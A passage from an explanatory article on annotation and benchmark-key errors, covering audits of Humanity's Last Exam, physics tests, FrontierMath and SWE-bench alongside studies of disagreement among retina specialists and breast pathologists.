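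But the organiser can plant only mistakes that somebody already knows about, and planted items are often too easy. For example, the raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* also saw pairs of identical responses. Recognising these pairs shows that the raters are paying attention, but it is little evidence that they can judge similarity of meaning.

A good score on known items also doesn't show where the remaining errors fall. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) considered labelers who flagged as many comments as the reference did and agreed with it at a kappa of 0.9. It calculated that in five of seven populations, such labelers could still disagree about the direction of a trend with depth in the conversation.

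Stronger experts can check real items, including ones whose flaws nobody anticipated, but the choice of items matters. If five labelers judge each item, the unanimous verdicts are wrong about 0.1% of the time on panel A, 17% on panel B and 20% on panel C. An expert can therefore distinguish panel A from the other two by rechecking a random sample of unanimous verdicts, which is impossible from the labels alone. Medical researchers have tried rechecking only the disagreements, by giving a further test to patients whose first two results conflict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, advises against this because the resulting estimates are biased.

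Experts also make random errors, and they may have learned the same mistake as the people they are checking. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, studied expert audits of 42,611 search-relevance tasks by 751 labelers. They trained a program to predict which labels the experts would overturn, and checking those first made audits of music searches about 40% more efficient. However, the experts had helped to write the guidelines, and the audits counted as errors only violations of those guidelines. If the guidelines were wrong, labelers who followed them would still pass the audit. Peters and colleagues also caution that comparing labels with a model's predictions can miss errors that the model shares with people.

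A trusted set also needs to be checked for shared blind spots. *VGGSounder* (2025) used one to anchor its Dawid-Skene estimates for labels on video and sound. Each trusted item had five independent annotations, which protects well against one person's slip but much less against a mistake all five would make.

A project can give the same people more time or better tools instead of finding better people. If graders who missed a flaw in an hour catch it when given a week, they probably lacked time. But a second look might have helped even without the extra time, so some graders should repeat the task under the original conditions for comparison. If graders still miss the flaw after a week, they may lack something other than time. Tools can also create new blind spots, for example when everyone looks up a theorem in the same textbook and the textbook states it wrongly.

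Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the original item. A patient develops the disease or stays well, and a program that reviewers approved crashes or keeps running. If outcomes repeatedly contradict unanimous verdicts of a particular kind, the reviewers probably share a blind spot. Chance can still make a sound forecast look bad in a single case, and treatment can prevent the outcome a doctor predicted.

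People often observe outcomes only for the items that labelers passed. Chang and Zhang give the example of a conference where three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. The reviewers may have found all the acceptable papers or as few as 13% of them, because no expert has read the other 800. If experts read 192 of those at random, they could estimate the number of missed papers to within 50. A fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would find at most 30 more.

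Formal proof gives the strongest evidence where it is available. If every grader rejects an argument and the Lean kernel accepts a faithful formal version of it, the graders were wrong. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Failing to produce a formal version is much weaker evidence against the argument.

### Two attempts to split up real errors

Chew and colleagues applied their framework to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people labeled the pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their labels in writing. Two months later, without knowing who had written what, the same four people judged whether each label and its explanation made sense.

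The analysis used two definitions of error. The first took the label with the most approval in the second round as the reference answer. Under this definition, the log-odds of an error varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74) than between labelers (0.30). The odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. That figure is partly circular, because an item counted as ambiguous if the annotators had approved more than one label for it.

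The second definition counted a label as an error if the labeler later rejected their own explanation. Under this definition, the standard deviation was 1.19 between labelers and only 0.05 between items. A third analysis examined who approved whose labels. Some people were much stricter than others, and certain pairs approved each other's reasoning unusually often. Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people explain more of the disagreement than item difficulty does. They acknowledge that a pair may think alike because of a shared shortcut or similar training, so their agreement doesn't necessarily mean they hold an equally valid view.

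The study is good evidence that disagreement has a structure, though four people are a small sample for estimating how much labelers vary. It can't measure a blind spot, because the reference answers come from the same four people. If all four misread a sentence the same way, their reading becomes the reference and the item looks easy. The study also provides less evidence about occasion noise than the two-month gap suggests, because its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label, with and without the explanation, not labels from two sittings.

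Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, used new labelers instead of having the same ones label the items again. They took four education datasets that rate items in ordered categories, for example by how grammatical a learner's sentence is, and treated the published labels as correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 each labeled 150 items from each dataset. Two graduate students in education labeled 40 of the same items under the same instructions, with no time limit, to show how hard the task was for careful people.

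The study divides a model's errors into a part due to the task and a part due to the model. If people make a certain type of error on a share H of items and the model on a share M, then

task-driven error = M × H / (H + M)

and the rest is the model's own. Xu and colleagues calculate this separately for labels that are one category off and for labels that are further off. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but the task-driven part differed by less than 1%. Better prompts also left it largely unchanged. They infer that better models and prompts do little about errors that come from ambiguity in the task.

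Much of this stability comes from the formula itself. Suppose people err on 10% of items and a new model reduces its errors from 30% to 20%. The task-driven part falls only from 7.5% to 6.7%, while the model's own part falls from 22.5% to 13.3%. The formula would give these same figures whatever kind of error the new model had fixed.

The formula also uses only the two rates, so it gives the same result whether the people and the model failed on the same items or on different ones. Counting the items that both got wrong would be a better test, but it still wouldn't separate an ambiguous question from one that was too hard for both. The students made more of the corresponding errors on the tasks they found unclear, so they did notice real differences between the tasks. But Xu and colleagues class a lack of expertise as random error, and more labels remove that error only if the labelers have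 different gaps in their expertise.

### More labels or better ones

Suppose a project has five labels for each of 1,000 items and $100,000 left to spend. An ordinary label costs $10 and a specialist's verdict costs $100, so the project can buy either ten more ordinary labels or one specialist verdict per item. The specialist is right 95% of the time, including on items in the panel's blind spot, and her verdict replaces the majority's. The table gives the expected number of wrong answers.

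| Purchase | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 58 | 110 | 200 |
| Ten more ordinary labels per item | 4 | 100 | 200 |
| A specialist verdict on every item | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Ordinary labels are by far the better purchase for panel A, and the specialist is for panels B and C. The project team doesn't know which panel it has, but it can find out by paying the specialist $5,000 to review 50 randomly chosen items on which all five labelers agreed. She would disagree with about 2 or 3 of the verdicts on panel A, nearly always because of her own mistakes, and with about 10 on panel B and 11 or 12 on panel C.

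The benefit also depends on which items she reviews. If she reviewed only panel B's 600 unanimous items, the number of wrong answers would fall from 110 to about 40, lower than if she had reviewed everything. Many would instead send her only the 400 or so disputed items, which would cost $40,000 and raise the number of wrong answers to about 120, because the majority is already right on 97% of those items and she would be right on about 95%. On panel A, having her review the unanimous items would do harm, because almost all of those verdicts are correct and she would get one in twenty wrong.

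## How often is the expert answer itself wrong on the hardest questions?

An answer key is a list of expert labels, each often produced by only one or two people. A specialist writes a question and its reference answer, a colleague may look them over, and a program then marks every model against that answer. Because nobody averages the answers of several experts, a random error, such as a minus sign the specialist drops at the end of a long calculation, stays in the key and affects every later test.

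In 2026, three teams rechecked some of the hardest benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. Each team found flaws in more than 40% of the questions in at least one benchmark. The share of wrong reference answers is lower, because these counts include vague questions and, in one case, bad explanations of correct answers.

### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 50 of its reference answers are wrong. Assume for simplicity that no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that solves half of the 950 sound questions fails the other 475 and appears to fail the 50 with wrong keys, so wrong keys make up about 10% of its apparent failures. If *e* is the share of wrong keys and *s* the share of sound questions that the model solves, wrong keys make up this share of its apparent failures:

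e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

If 95% of the answer key is correct, errors in the key account for about 34% of the marked failures of a model that solves 90% of the sound questions, and about 72% for a model that solves 98%. The share rises because the stronger model has fewer real failures, while the key has the same number of errors. An audit could therefore find that most of a strong model's failures are due to the test even when the key is 95% correct.

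Some tests also start with more wrong answer keys because of how their makers chose the questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many subjects. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, which helped make the test, explains that several leading models had to get an exact-answer question wrong before human reviewers would consider it. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do no better than chance. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

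Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, again with 50 wrong keys, and the models used for filtering solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 wrong keys. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%, and human reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 50 to bring it back to 5%. If they catch none, a later model that solves 90% of the remaining sound questions will score only 71%, and wrong keys will account for 50 of its 69 apparent failures. No model could score above 79% without giving some wrong answers.

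HLE's reviewers were poorly placed to catch many wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The article reports that the research company FutureHouse found wrong or misleading answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. The prizes, worth up to $5,000 per question, may have made the problem worse. A question could win only if the models failed to give the listed answer, which also happens when the question contains a subtle mistake or an unstated assumption.

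The filter does remove wrong keys that come from a misconception the author shares with the models, because the models match the key and the question is rejected as too easy. HLE should therefore contain many mistakes peculiar to one author and fewer blind spots that people shared with the models of the time, whereas a test without such a filter keeps both.

### An audit of six physics tests

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review questions that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to get wrong. The Yale-led project followed earlier audits that found faulty items in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and in programming tests. For the physics part of HLE, the model had up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only questions. On 98 of them, none of its answers matched the answer key, and the physicists reviewed only those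 98.

The reviewers assigned each of the 98 cases to one of three causes. In a model error, the question and reference answer were sound and the model was wrong. In a grader error, the model's answer was right but the grading program rejected it, for example because it didn't recognise an equivalent formula. In a benchmark error, the test itself had a defect, such as a wrong reference answer, contradictory conditions, or a missing assumption that a reader couldn't infer. The reviewers attributed 86 cases to benchmark errors, 4 to grader errors and 8 to model errors.

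| Benchmark | Questions tested | Questions audited | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics consist largely of exercises and exam-style problems, while experts wrote new questions for HLE, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. The expert-written tests had more defects relative to their size, which fits the expectation that harder questions have more errors. But HLE's entry filter probably contributed too, and the reviewers checked every CMT-Benchmark question and 56 of CritPt's 70, whether or not the model had missed them. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the apparent failures came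 from crude grading programs. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

A defective question counted as a benchmark error regardless of the model's answer, and some of these questions have no single correct answer. The figure of 86 is therefore not the number of questions the model answered correctly.

After Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The rise follows almost directly from the deletions, so it isn't separate confirmation of the audit. The model averaged about 96 correct answers on the original 202 questions and about 91 on the remaining 116. If the reviewers were too quick to blame the benchmark, the new score is too high.

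CMT-Benchmark, a test of the theory of solids and liquids, provides better evidence. Experts repaired 29 of its 30 defective questions and dropped the other, so the model had to give the corrected answers to gain credit. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading program. Some repairs could still be wrong, since only one reviewer worked on each question.

Among the three expert-written tests, the model's score rose most on CritPt, from 32.3% to 87.5%, but defective questions explain little of the rise. The official reference answers are secret, so the reviewers derived their own. By those answers, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions before any were revised. The 14 unaudited questions can't explain the gap between 32.3% and 82.6%, because the model would have scored 66% overall even if it had failed all of them. Ansari and colleagues suspect the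 original grading. Without seeing the official answers, they can't rule out that some are wrong.

### How many people checked each case?

Two reviewers read 84 of the 98 HLE-Physics cases, and one reviewer read the other 14. The pairs disagreed on 24 cases, which a third review settled. In each dispute, one reviewer blamed the benchmark, while the other blamed the model (13 cases) or the grader (11 cases). Two reviewers must have agreed on at least 48 of the 86 benchmark errors, because at most 38 could have been disputed or read by only one reviewer.

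This is reasonable evidence that defects are common, but weaker evidence for the exact number. The reviewers were physics PhD students, who could skip questions outside their expertise. A student might call a question ambiguous because it leaves out a convention that every specialist in the subfield assumes. The students also had no category for cases they could not decide.

The reviewers also saw the model's answer and a preliminary review by an AI system. If that review contained a persuasive mistake, it could have misled both members of a pair, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. Reviewers for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, which makes them less likely to accept someone else's mistaken argument.

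A model can also repeat a mistake so consistently that a correct answer key looks suspicious. One HLE-Physics question concerns a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts on the corrected test, GPT-5.6-Sol wrongly applied an argument about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing positions. The argument doesn't hold without a further assumption, because the fragments may land at different times.

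### Rechecking the whole of HLE

For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions, including those that models had apparently answered correctly. They judged each question, its reference answer and the explanation behind the answer separately.

In the first stage, outside specialists assessed each item, and AI models repeatedly tried to solve it. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 items without changes. They required positive evidence that an item was sound, so finding no defect was not enough.

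Items that looked repairable went to a second stage. Two independent teams of experts each proposed corrections to the question, then the solution, then the answer. AI models suggested further corrections and checked the results for consistency, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. Repairs had to preserve the skill that the author wanted to test. This stage produced 1,143 repaired items. The remaining 689 stayed undecided.

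More than 668 of the 2,500 original answers were correct. Zhai and colleagues found that about half of the reference answers were valid even among the items that had not passed the first stage. Ten of the study's 19 types of defect concern only the explanation, which plays no part in normal scoring.

The score changes give a rough idea of how many repairs mattered. Seven models gained between 30 and 40 percentage points on the text-only items whose question or answer the team changed, and between 8 and 12 points on all the text-only items. The overall gain was about 26% of the gain on the changed items for five of the models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. If scores on the unchanged items stayed about the same, the team must have changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only items. That share is a better estimate of the defects that affect scores than the 46% of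 items the team repaired, although it leaves out any defects among the undecided items.

All seven models also did better on the repaired items than on the corrected test as a whole. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for instance, scored 52% on the repaired items and 43% overall. The entry filter could produce this pattern, because it admitted sound questions only if they were difficult but could admit easy ones if their keys were wrong. The undecided items may also still contain wrong keys, which would lower the overall score. Because AI models helped with the repairs, some of the new answers may be closer to what models tend to say than to the truth. The study's results aren't enough to separate these explanations.

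### The 689 undecided items

An item stayed undecided if the experts could not agree, if settling it required an unusual assumption or an authoritative outside source, or if nobody available knew enough about the subject. The undecided set therefore mixes ambiguous items with items beyond the available experts' knowledge. Zhai and colleagues attached a note to each item explaining the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, so someone could separate the two kinds later.

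The undecided items also cluster in certain fields. The team concentrated its repairs on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could reliably determine the correct answer. It generally put items in the undecided set if they came from fields where methods of checking are less certain or conventions are more subjective. A large undecided share in the humanities partly reflects that policy.

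Physics was an exception among the sciences, because experts often could not decide whether an answer was right. Among the physics items that had not passed the first stage, fewer than 30% of the answers were valid and most of the rest were undecided. Among the comparable mathematics items, 60% were valid and 37% were wrong. Ansari and colleagues' students worked on many of the same questions and gave a definite verdict every time, so some of their 86 benchmark errors may be cases that the Alibaba team would have called undecided. Those questions would still be unfit for grading a model, since experts cannot settle them, but counting them as errors could overstate how often the expert who wrote the answer was wrong.

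### From one error in twenty to 42%

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that the research group Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in twenty.

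In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported a much larger number. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. On June 12, Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Together these made up 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4, which has the most difficult problems, was no worse than the other tiers, with 19 of its 50 problems corrected or removed.

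If 42% of the problems in the 2024 sample also had errors, the second reviewers found only about one in eight of them. The comparison is rough because Epoch added problems after 2024 and may have counted smaller errors in 2026. Even so, the difference is too large for chance to explain, unless the sample was very small.

Lack of time is a likely reason reviewers missed errors. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve, and the hardest ones take days. A reviewer who spends much less time reading the author's solution can follow the argument without redoing a long calculation. The author's mistake in that calculation may have been a random error, one she would not have made on another day. But every reviewer with the same limited time is likely to miss it, which makes it a blind spot for the reviewers. A third or fourth quick review would probably have done little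 to bring the 2024 estimate closer to the 2026 figure.

Some errors were in the question itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three problems that Epoch had already dealt with in January 2026. One had a faulty grading program, so Epoch could regrade the existing answers. Another had an incorrect problem statement, so Epoch had to correct it and run the models again. The third, a public sample problem, had a mistake in its wording, and several models that solved it exactly as written were marked wrong because their answers didn't match the key.

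### Slips, ambiguity and gaps in knowledge

A wrong reference answer reflects a blind spot if another specialist, working independently, would have made the same mistake. If she probably would not have, a second opinion can fix it. None of the three audits systematically tested whether other specialists would repeat the mistakes they found. Ansari and colleagues put every defect in the question or key into one category, and Epoch AI gives no breakdown of its corrections. The individual cases the audits describe are more informative.

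Several of the errors look like slips. An HLE question about the angles between four stars had a worked solution with the correct algebraic expression but an error in the final arithmetic. The PHYBench key for a question about two spacecraft was a formula that always equals zero. Zhai and colleagues found an HLE answer about the energy of an exciton, a bound pair of charges in a solid, with a negative sign where the quantity had to be positive. They also found that errors of notation or formatting that change a question's meaning made up 95% of the wording defects in computer science questions and 40% in mathematics questions. Fixing most of these errors probably requires more careful reading rather than more expertise.

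Other questions are ambiguous or incomplete. A CritPt question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two answers differ by a factor of four. The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the formula. A PRISM-Physics question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave neither a distance nor any timing data, so nobody could work out the answer, although the key listed one of the three options as correct.

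A CMT-Benchmark question on another magnetic model had both ambiguous wording and a wrong answer key. It didn't specify whether the system was a chain or had more dimensions, and the key left out a true statement. After the expert fixed the wording, three of the four statements were correct instead of two.

Real gaps in knowledge are harder to identify. One possible example from UGPhysics concerns a weight on a spring, slowed by friction. At a certain level of friction, called critical damping, the weight returns to rest as fast as it can without swinging past the resting point. According to the answer key, a weight with less friction could never reach that point sooner, but it can if it is free to overshoot. Students often learn that critical damping is the fastest way back, and a second physicist who remembered only that rule might well have approved the key. The reviewer who caught the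 mistake suggested that the question's author may have meant to include "without overshoot", in which case the problem was bad wording rather than a gap in knowledge.

An HLE medical question had a clearer factual error. Its answer key gave the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, as the source of a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The correct answer was the midbrain, and Zhai and colleagues judged that the key contradicted established neuroanatomy. A neurologist would probably have corrected it, so the gap was in the question writer's knowledge rather than the profession's. Across biology and medicine questions, wrong factual premises were the most common wording defect, at 33%.

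Zhai and colleagues classed about 70% or more of the defects in reference answers as "incorrect answer" in every subject they compared, and 97% in biology and medicine. But this category ranges from sign errors to misunderstood theory, and what counts as incorrect also depends on how the auditors read the question. One HLE item was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The item's author had answered that the rate would be below 100%, because the hardware does the two calculations in slightly different ways. The auditors changed this to exactly 100%, the value in theory. An engineer who measured the rate might side with the author, so it is doubtful that the original answer was an expert error.

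### Questions on which the model matched the key

For four of the six physics tests, Ansari and colleagues sent reviewers only the questions on which the model's answer didn't match the key, so nobody checked the 252 on which it did. If a question's writer and the model made the same mistake, the model earned a point and the question stayed in the corrected test. HLE-Physics therefore has at least 86 defective questions out of 202 (43%), provided the reviewers judged those 86 correctly.

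Reviewers examined every question in CMT-Benchmark, and their findings give an idea of what such an audit can miss. Before the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol had matched the key at least once in four attempts on 36 of the 50 questions. Only 20 questions had no defect, so at least 16 of those 36 were defective. In many of these cases, the model may have matched the key without any mistake about physics, simply by guessing the assumption that the author forgot to state. Even so, a match is weak evidence that a question is sound. On HLE, too, the models in Zhai and colleagues' study had scored between 8% and 20% on the items whose question or answer later needed repair.

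Auditing one model's failures can also distort comparisons with other models. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% on HLE-Physics before the audit, and 78.7% and 75.7% after it. A defective question on which GPT-5.6-Sol happened to match the answer key is still in the corrected test, where it can count against Fable 5. This may explain some of the new three-point gap, although the gap could also be chance.

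The obvious remedy is to audit a random sample of the matches as well, but the sample would need to be fairly large. If eight of the 104 HLE-Physics questions that the model matched were defective, a careful review of 30 of them would still miss all eight about 6% of the time. The reviewers would also need enough time and knowledge to recognise a defect. Epoch AI's 2024 check also used a random sample, and its estimate was about an eighth of the figure the group published in 2026.

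## What lies behind disagreement among qualified experts?

The audits of answer keys mostly compared an author's answer with the verdicts of one or two reviewers, so they show little about how a larger group of experts would have judged the same item. In software, medicine and academic publishing, researchers have given the same hard items to several qualified people, and some also investigated why the verdicts differed.

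Experts may disagree because they judge inconsistently, apply different standards or interpret an ambiguous question differently. One of them may also have missed evidence, such as a tiny lesion in an image. Missing it is a blind spot if most similar experts would miss it too, and a random error otherwise.

### Software tasks that three reviewers approved

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from 2023. In each task, a model gets a description of a problem in an open-source Python project and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests taken from the project developers' own fix serve as the answer key, so a correct solution can fail merely because it differs from theirs.

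OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers rate 1,699 tasks, with three developers separately rating each one. They used a scale from 0 to 3 to rate how incomplete the task's description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if even one of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 or reported another major problem. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

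A defective problem could get into SWE-bench Verified only if all three developers who reviewed it missed the defect or considered it minor. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the issues they reported. They found material defects in 82 of the problems (59.4%). That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed. But if the engineers were right, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are defective.

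In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram-drawing program recognise Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a solution that used another name would fail. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three issues in one change, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

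Random error alone could explain why so many defective tasks passed the 2024 screening. About 540 tasks passed, and if 16% of them were defective, the developers missed nearly 90. They removed about 1,160 others. If all the removals were justified, the screening missed 7% of the defective tasks, which is what would happen if three developers each independently missed 41% of them (0.41³ ≈ 0.07). If only half the removals were justified, each developer would have to miss about 51%.

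The totals fit a shared blind spot equally well. Someone who has just read the tests may find the name "get_annotation" so natural that she doesn't think of a solution without it. A reviewer may need to know the project to notice that a set of tests covers three separate issues, and OpenAI notes that the developers were not necessarily experts in the code they reviewed. The 2026 audit doesn't settle the question, because it used more reviewers, added a second check and concentrated on problems that already looked suspicious, and any of these changes could have exposed the defects.

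The root cause in at least 75 of the 82 problems was an ambiguous description that allowed solutions the tests rejected. It is less clear why the 2024 developers approved these problems. Some may have missed the mismatch, while others may have noticed it and rated it a 1. OpenAI released the developers' ratings, so anyone with a list of the defective problems could count how often each happened.

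### Where engineers and AI agents differed

The February 2026 article recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, largely because models seemed to have memorised fewer of its solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and human engineers then separately reviewed the flagged tasks.

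The agents could run the tests and explore the project's code. They investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each task, forming their own judgment before looking at the filter's analysis, and classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The agents may have found fewer cases because their investigations drew on models' failures, and a test that is too easy to pass produces few of them.

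The agents and the engineers probably also applied different standards. The agents tried to separate real gaps in a description from ambiguity that a programmer could resolve by studying nearby code. The engineers worked mainly from the description, the tests and the reference solution, so the same gap may have looked more serious to them. The engineers also found several defects in one task more often than the agents did. Where the agents had assigned a type of defect, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases.

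The net gap of 49 tasks therefore seems to come mostly from differing standards and from one group examining some of the evidence more closely. The totals don't show how much random error the five engineers made. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common label, but the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how readily they call a sound task broken and how many of the other 445 are defective.

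### Eye disease that a majority missed

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors grade photographs of the eye on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced form. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 usable photographs. The specialists then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached consensus.

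The panel's consensus was that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of them, and a majority vote caught 88%. Of the 25 photographs the vote missed, it had graded 22 as "no disease". The panel discussed only photographs with some disagreement, so in each of those 22 cases the vote must have overruled the one specialist who had seen signs of disease.

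These misses look much like random error. If the three specialists had missed cases independently at their individual rates, a majority of them would have missed about 13% of cases, and the majority actually missed 12%. However, the study can't reveal disease that all three missed, because those photographs never came up for discussion.

The specialists found mild disease much harder to detect. Most of them saw no disease in 58 of the 125 photographs that were graded as mild by consensus. If the misses were independent, each specialist must have overlooked mild disease about half the time, and at that rate adding more voters hardly helps. Discussion helps because one specialist can point to the lesion. Of the 113 grades that changed in discussion, 97 became more severe.

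Krause and colleagues also compared the specialists' consensus with the majority grade of three general ophthalmologists. A specialist reviewed the 193 disagreements and assigned a likely reason to each. In 74 cases (38%), the ophthalmologists had overlooked a lesion, usually a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In 92 cases (48%), the two groups disagreed about what a visible mark was, for example a lesion or dust on the lens. In another 26 cases (13%), they disagreed about the extent of the damage.

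These figures are a reasonable estimate of how much evidence the ophthalmologists missed, but the person who assigned the reasons already knew the consensus. Each doctor graded each photograph only once, so some misses may be occasional lapses and others habits. Mistakes about dust and lens flaws are likely to recur, because a camera flaw appears in many photographs.

Some of the disagreement among the specialists came from ambiguity in the grading scale. They found that the official definitions did not always make clear whether a photograph with many haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. Many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. They had also been using different rules for swelling near the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), while the study's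 protocol counted only those within one.

The choice between a vote and a consensus also affected how AI systems were evaluated. Krause and colleagues tested whether a model detected disease better when it received sharper images. When the majority vote was the answer key, sharper images raised the model's score for detecting mild or worse disease by less than 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the consensus was the key, the score rose from 0.952 to 0.984. Sharper images make microaneurysms easier to detect, but a model gets no credit for detecting lesions that the answer key leaves out.

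Many test sets don't have such a carefully prepared key. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test AI systems that analyse eye images. Of these datasets, 17% were labeled by one person, 26% by two, and 25% by three or more. The number of labelers was not specified for the rest.

A consensus seems reproducible, though it can still be wrong. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels that settled their disagreements through an online tool reached grades very close to those from an established adjudication procedure, with weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96.

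### Breast biopsies and the boundary of atypia

Pathologists examine breast tissue under a microscope and place it in categories that run from benign to invasive cancer. The categories in between are atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 practising pathologists to read 60 biopsies each from a set of 240. Three leading specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. Each first read all 240 biopsies alone. All three agreed on 180, and they settled the rest in discussion.

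| Reference diagnosis | Practising pathologists who matched it | Panel members who had matched it before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

Overall, 75.3% of the practising pathologists' readings matched the reference diagnosis. The test set contained a much larger share of difficult cases than everyday practice does. CancerNetwork describes a later analysis that adjusted for this and estimated that the reference panel would confirm 92.3% of readings based on a single slide. The panel would still overturn most diagnoses of atypia, reclassifying 53.6% of them as benign.

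One biopsy showed mostly DCIS, with a small area where the cancer had begun to invade the surrounding tissue. Two of the three panel members missed that area at first, and the panel confirmed the invasion when it met. A majority vote on their first readings would have resulted in the less serious diagnosis.

In *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology* (2014), Allison, Reisch and colleagues analysed transcripts of 16 hours of discussion by a panel of pathologists, covering 201 cases. Some disagreements came from poor slides or from mistakes in translating a written diagnosis into a category. But most of those that came from the pathologists themselves were differences of opinion about whether a biopsy met the criteria for a diagnosis, especially atypia. The panel members could all see the same cells and still disagree about whether they were abnormal enough to meet the criteria.

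Experts may disagree because they apply different standards or because the criteria are ambiguous, and the two causes are hard to separate. Elmore and colleagues point out that the diagnostic categories divide a continuous range of appearances. They also gave the practising pathologists no standard definitions. One biopsy that the panel called atypia received 13 diagnoses of atypia, 9 of benign tissue and 5 of DCIS.

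Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read at least 20. That gap is too small for lack of practice to explain most of the disagreement.

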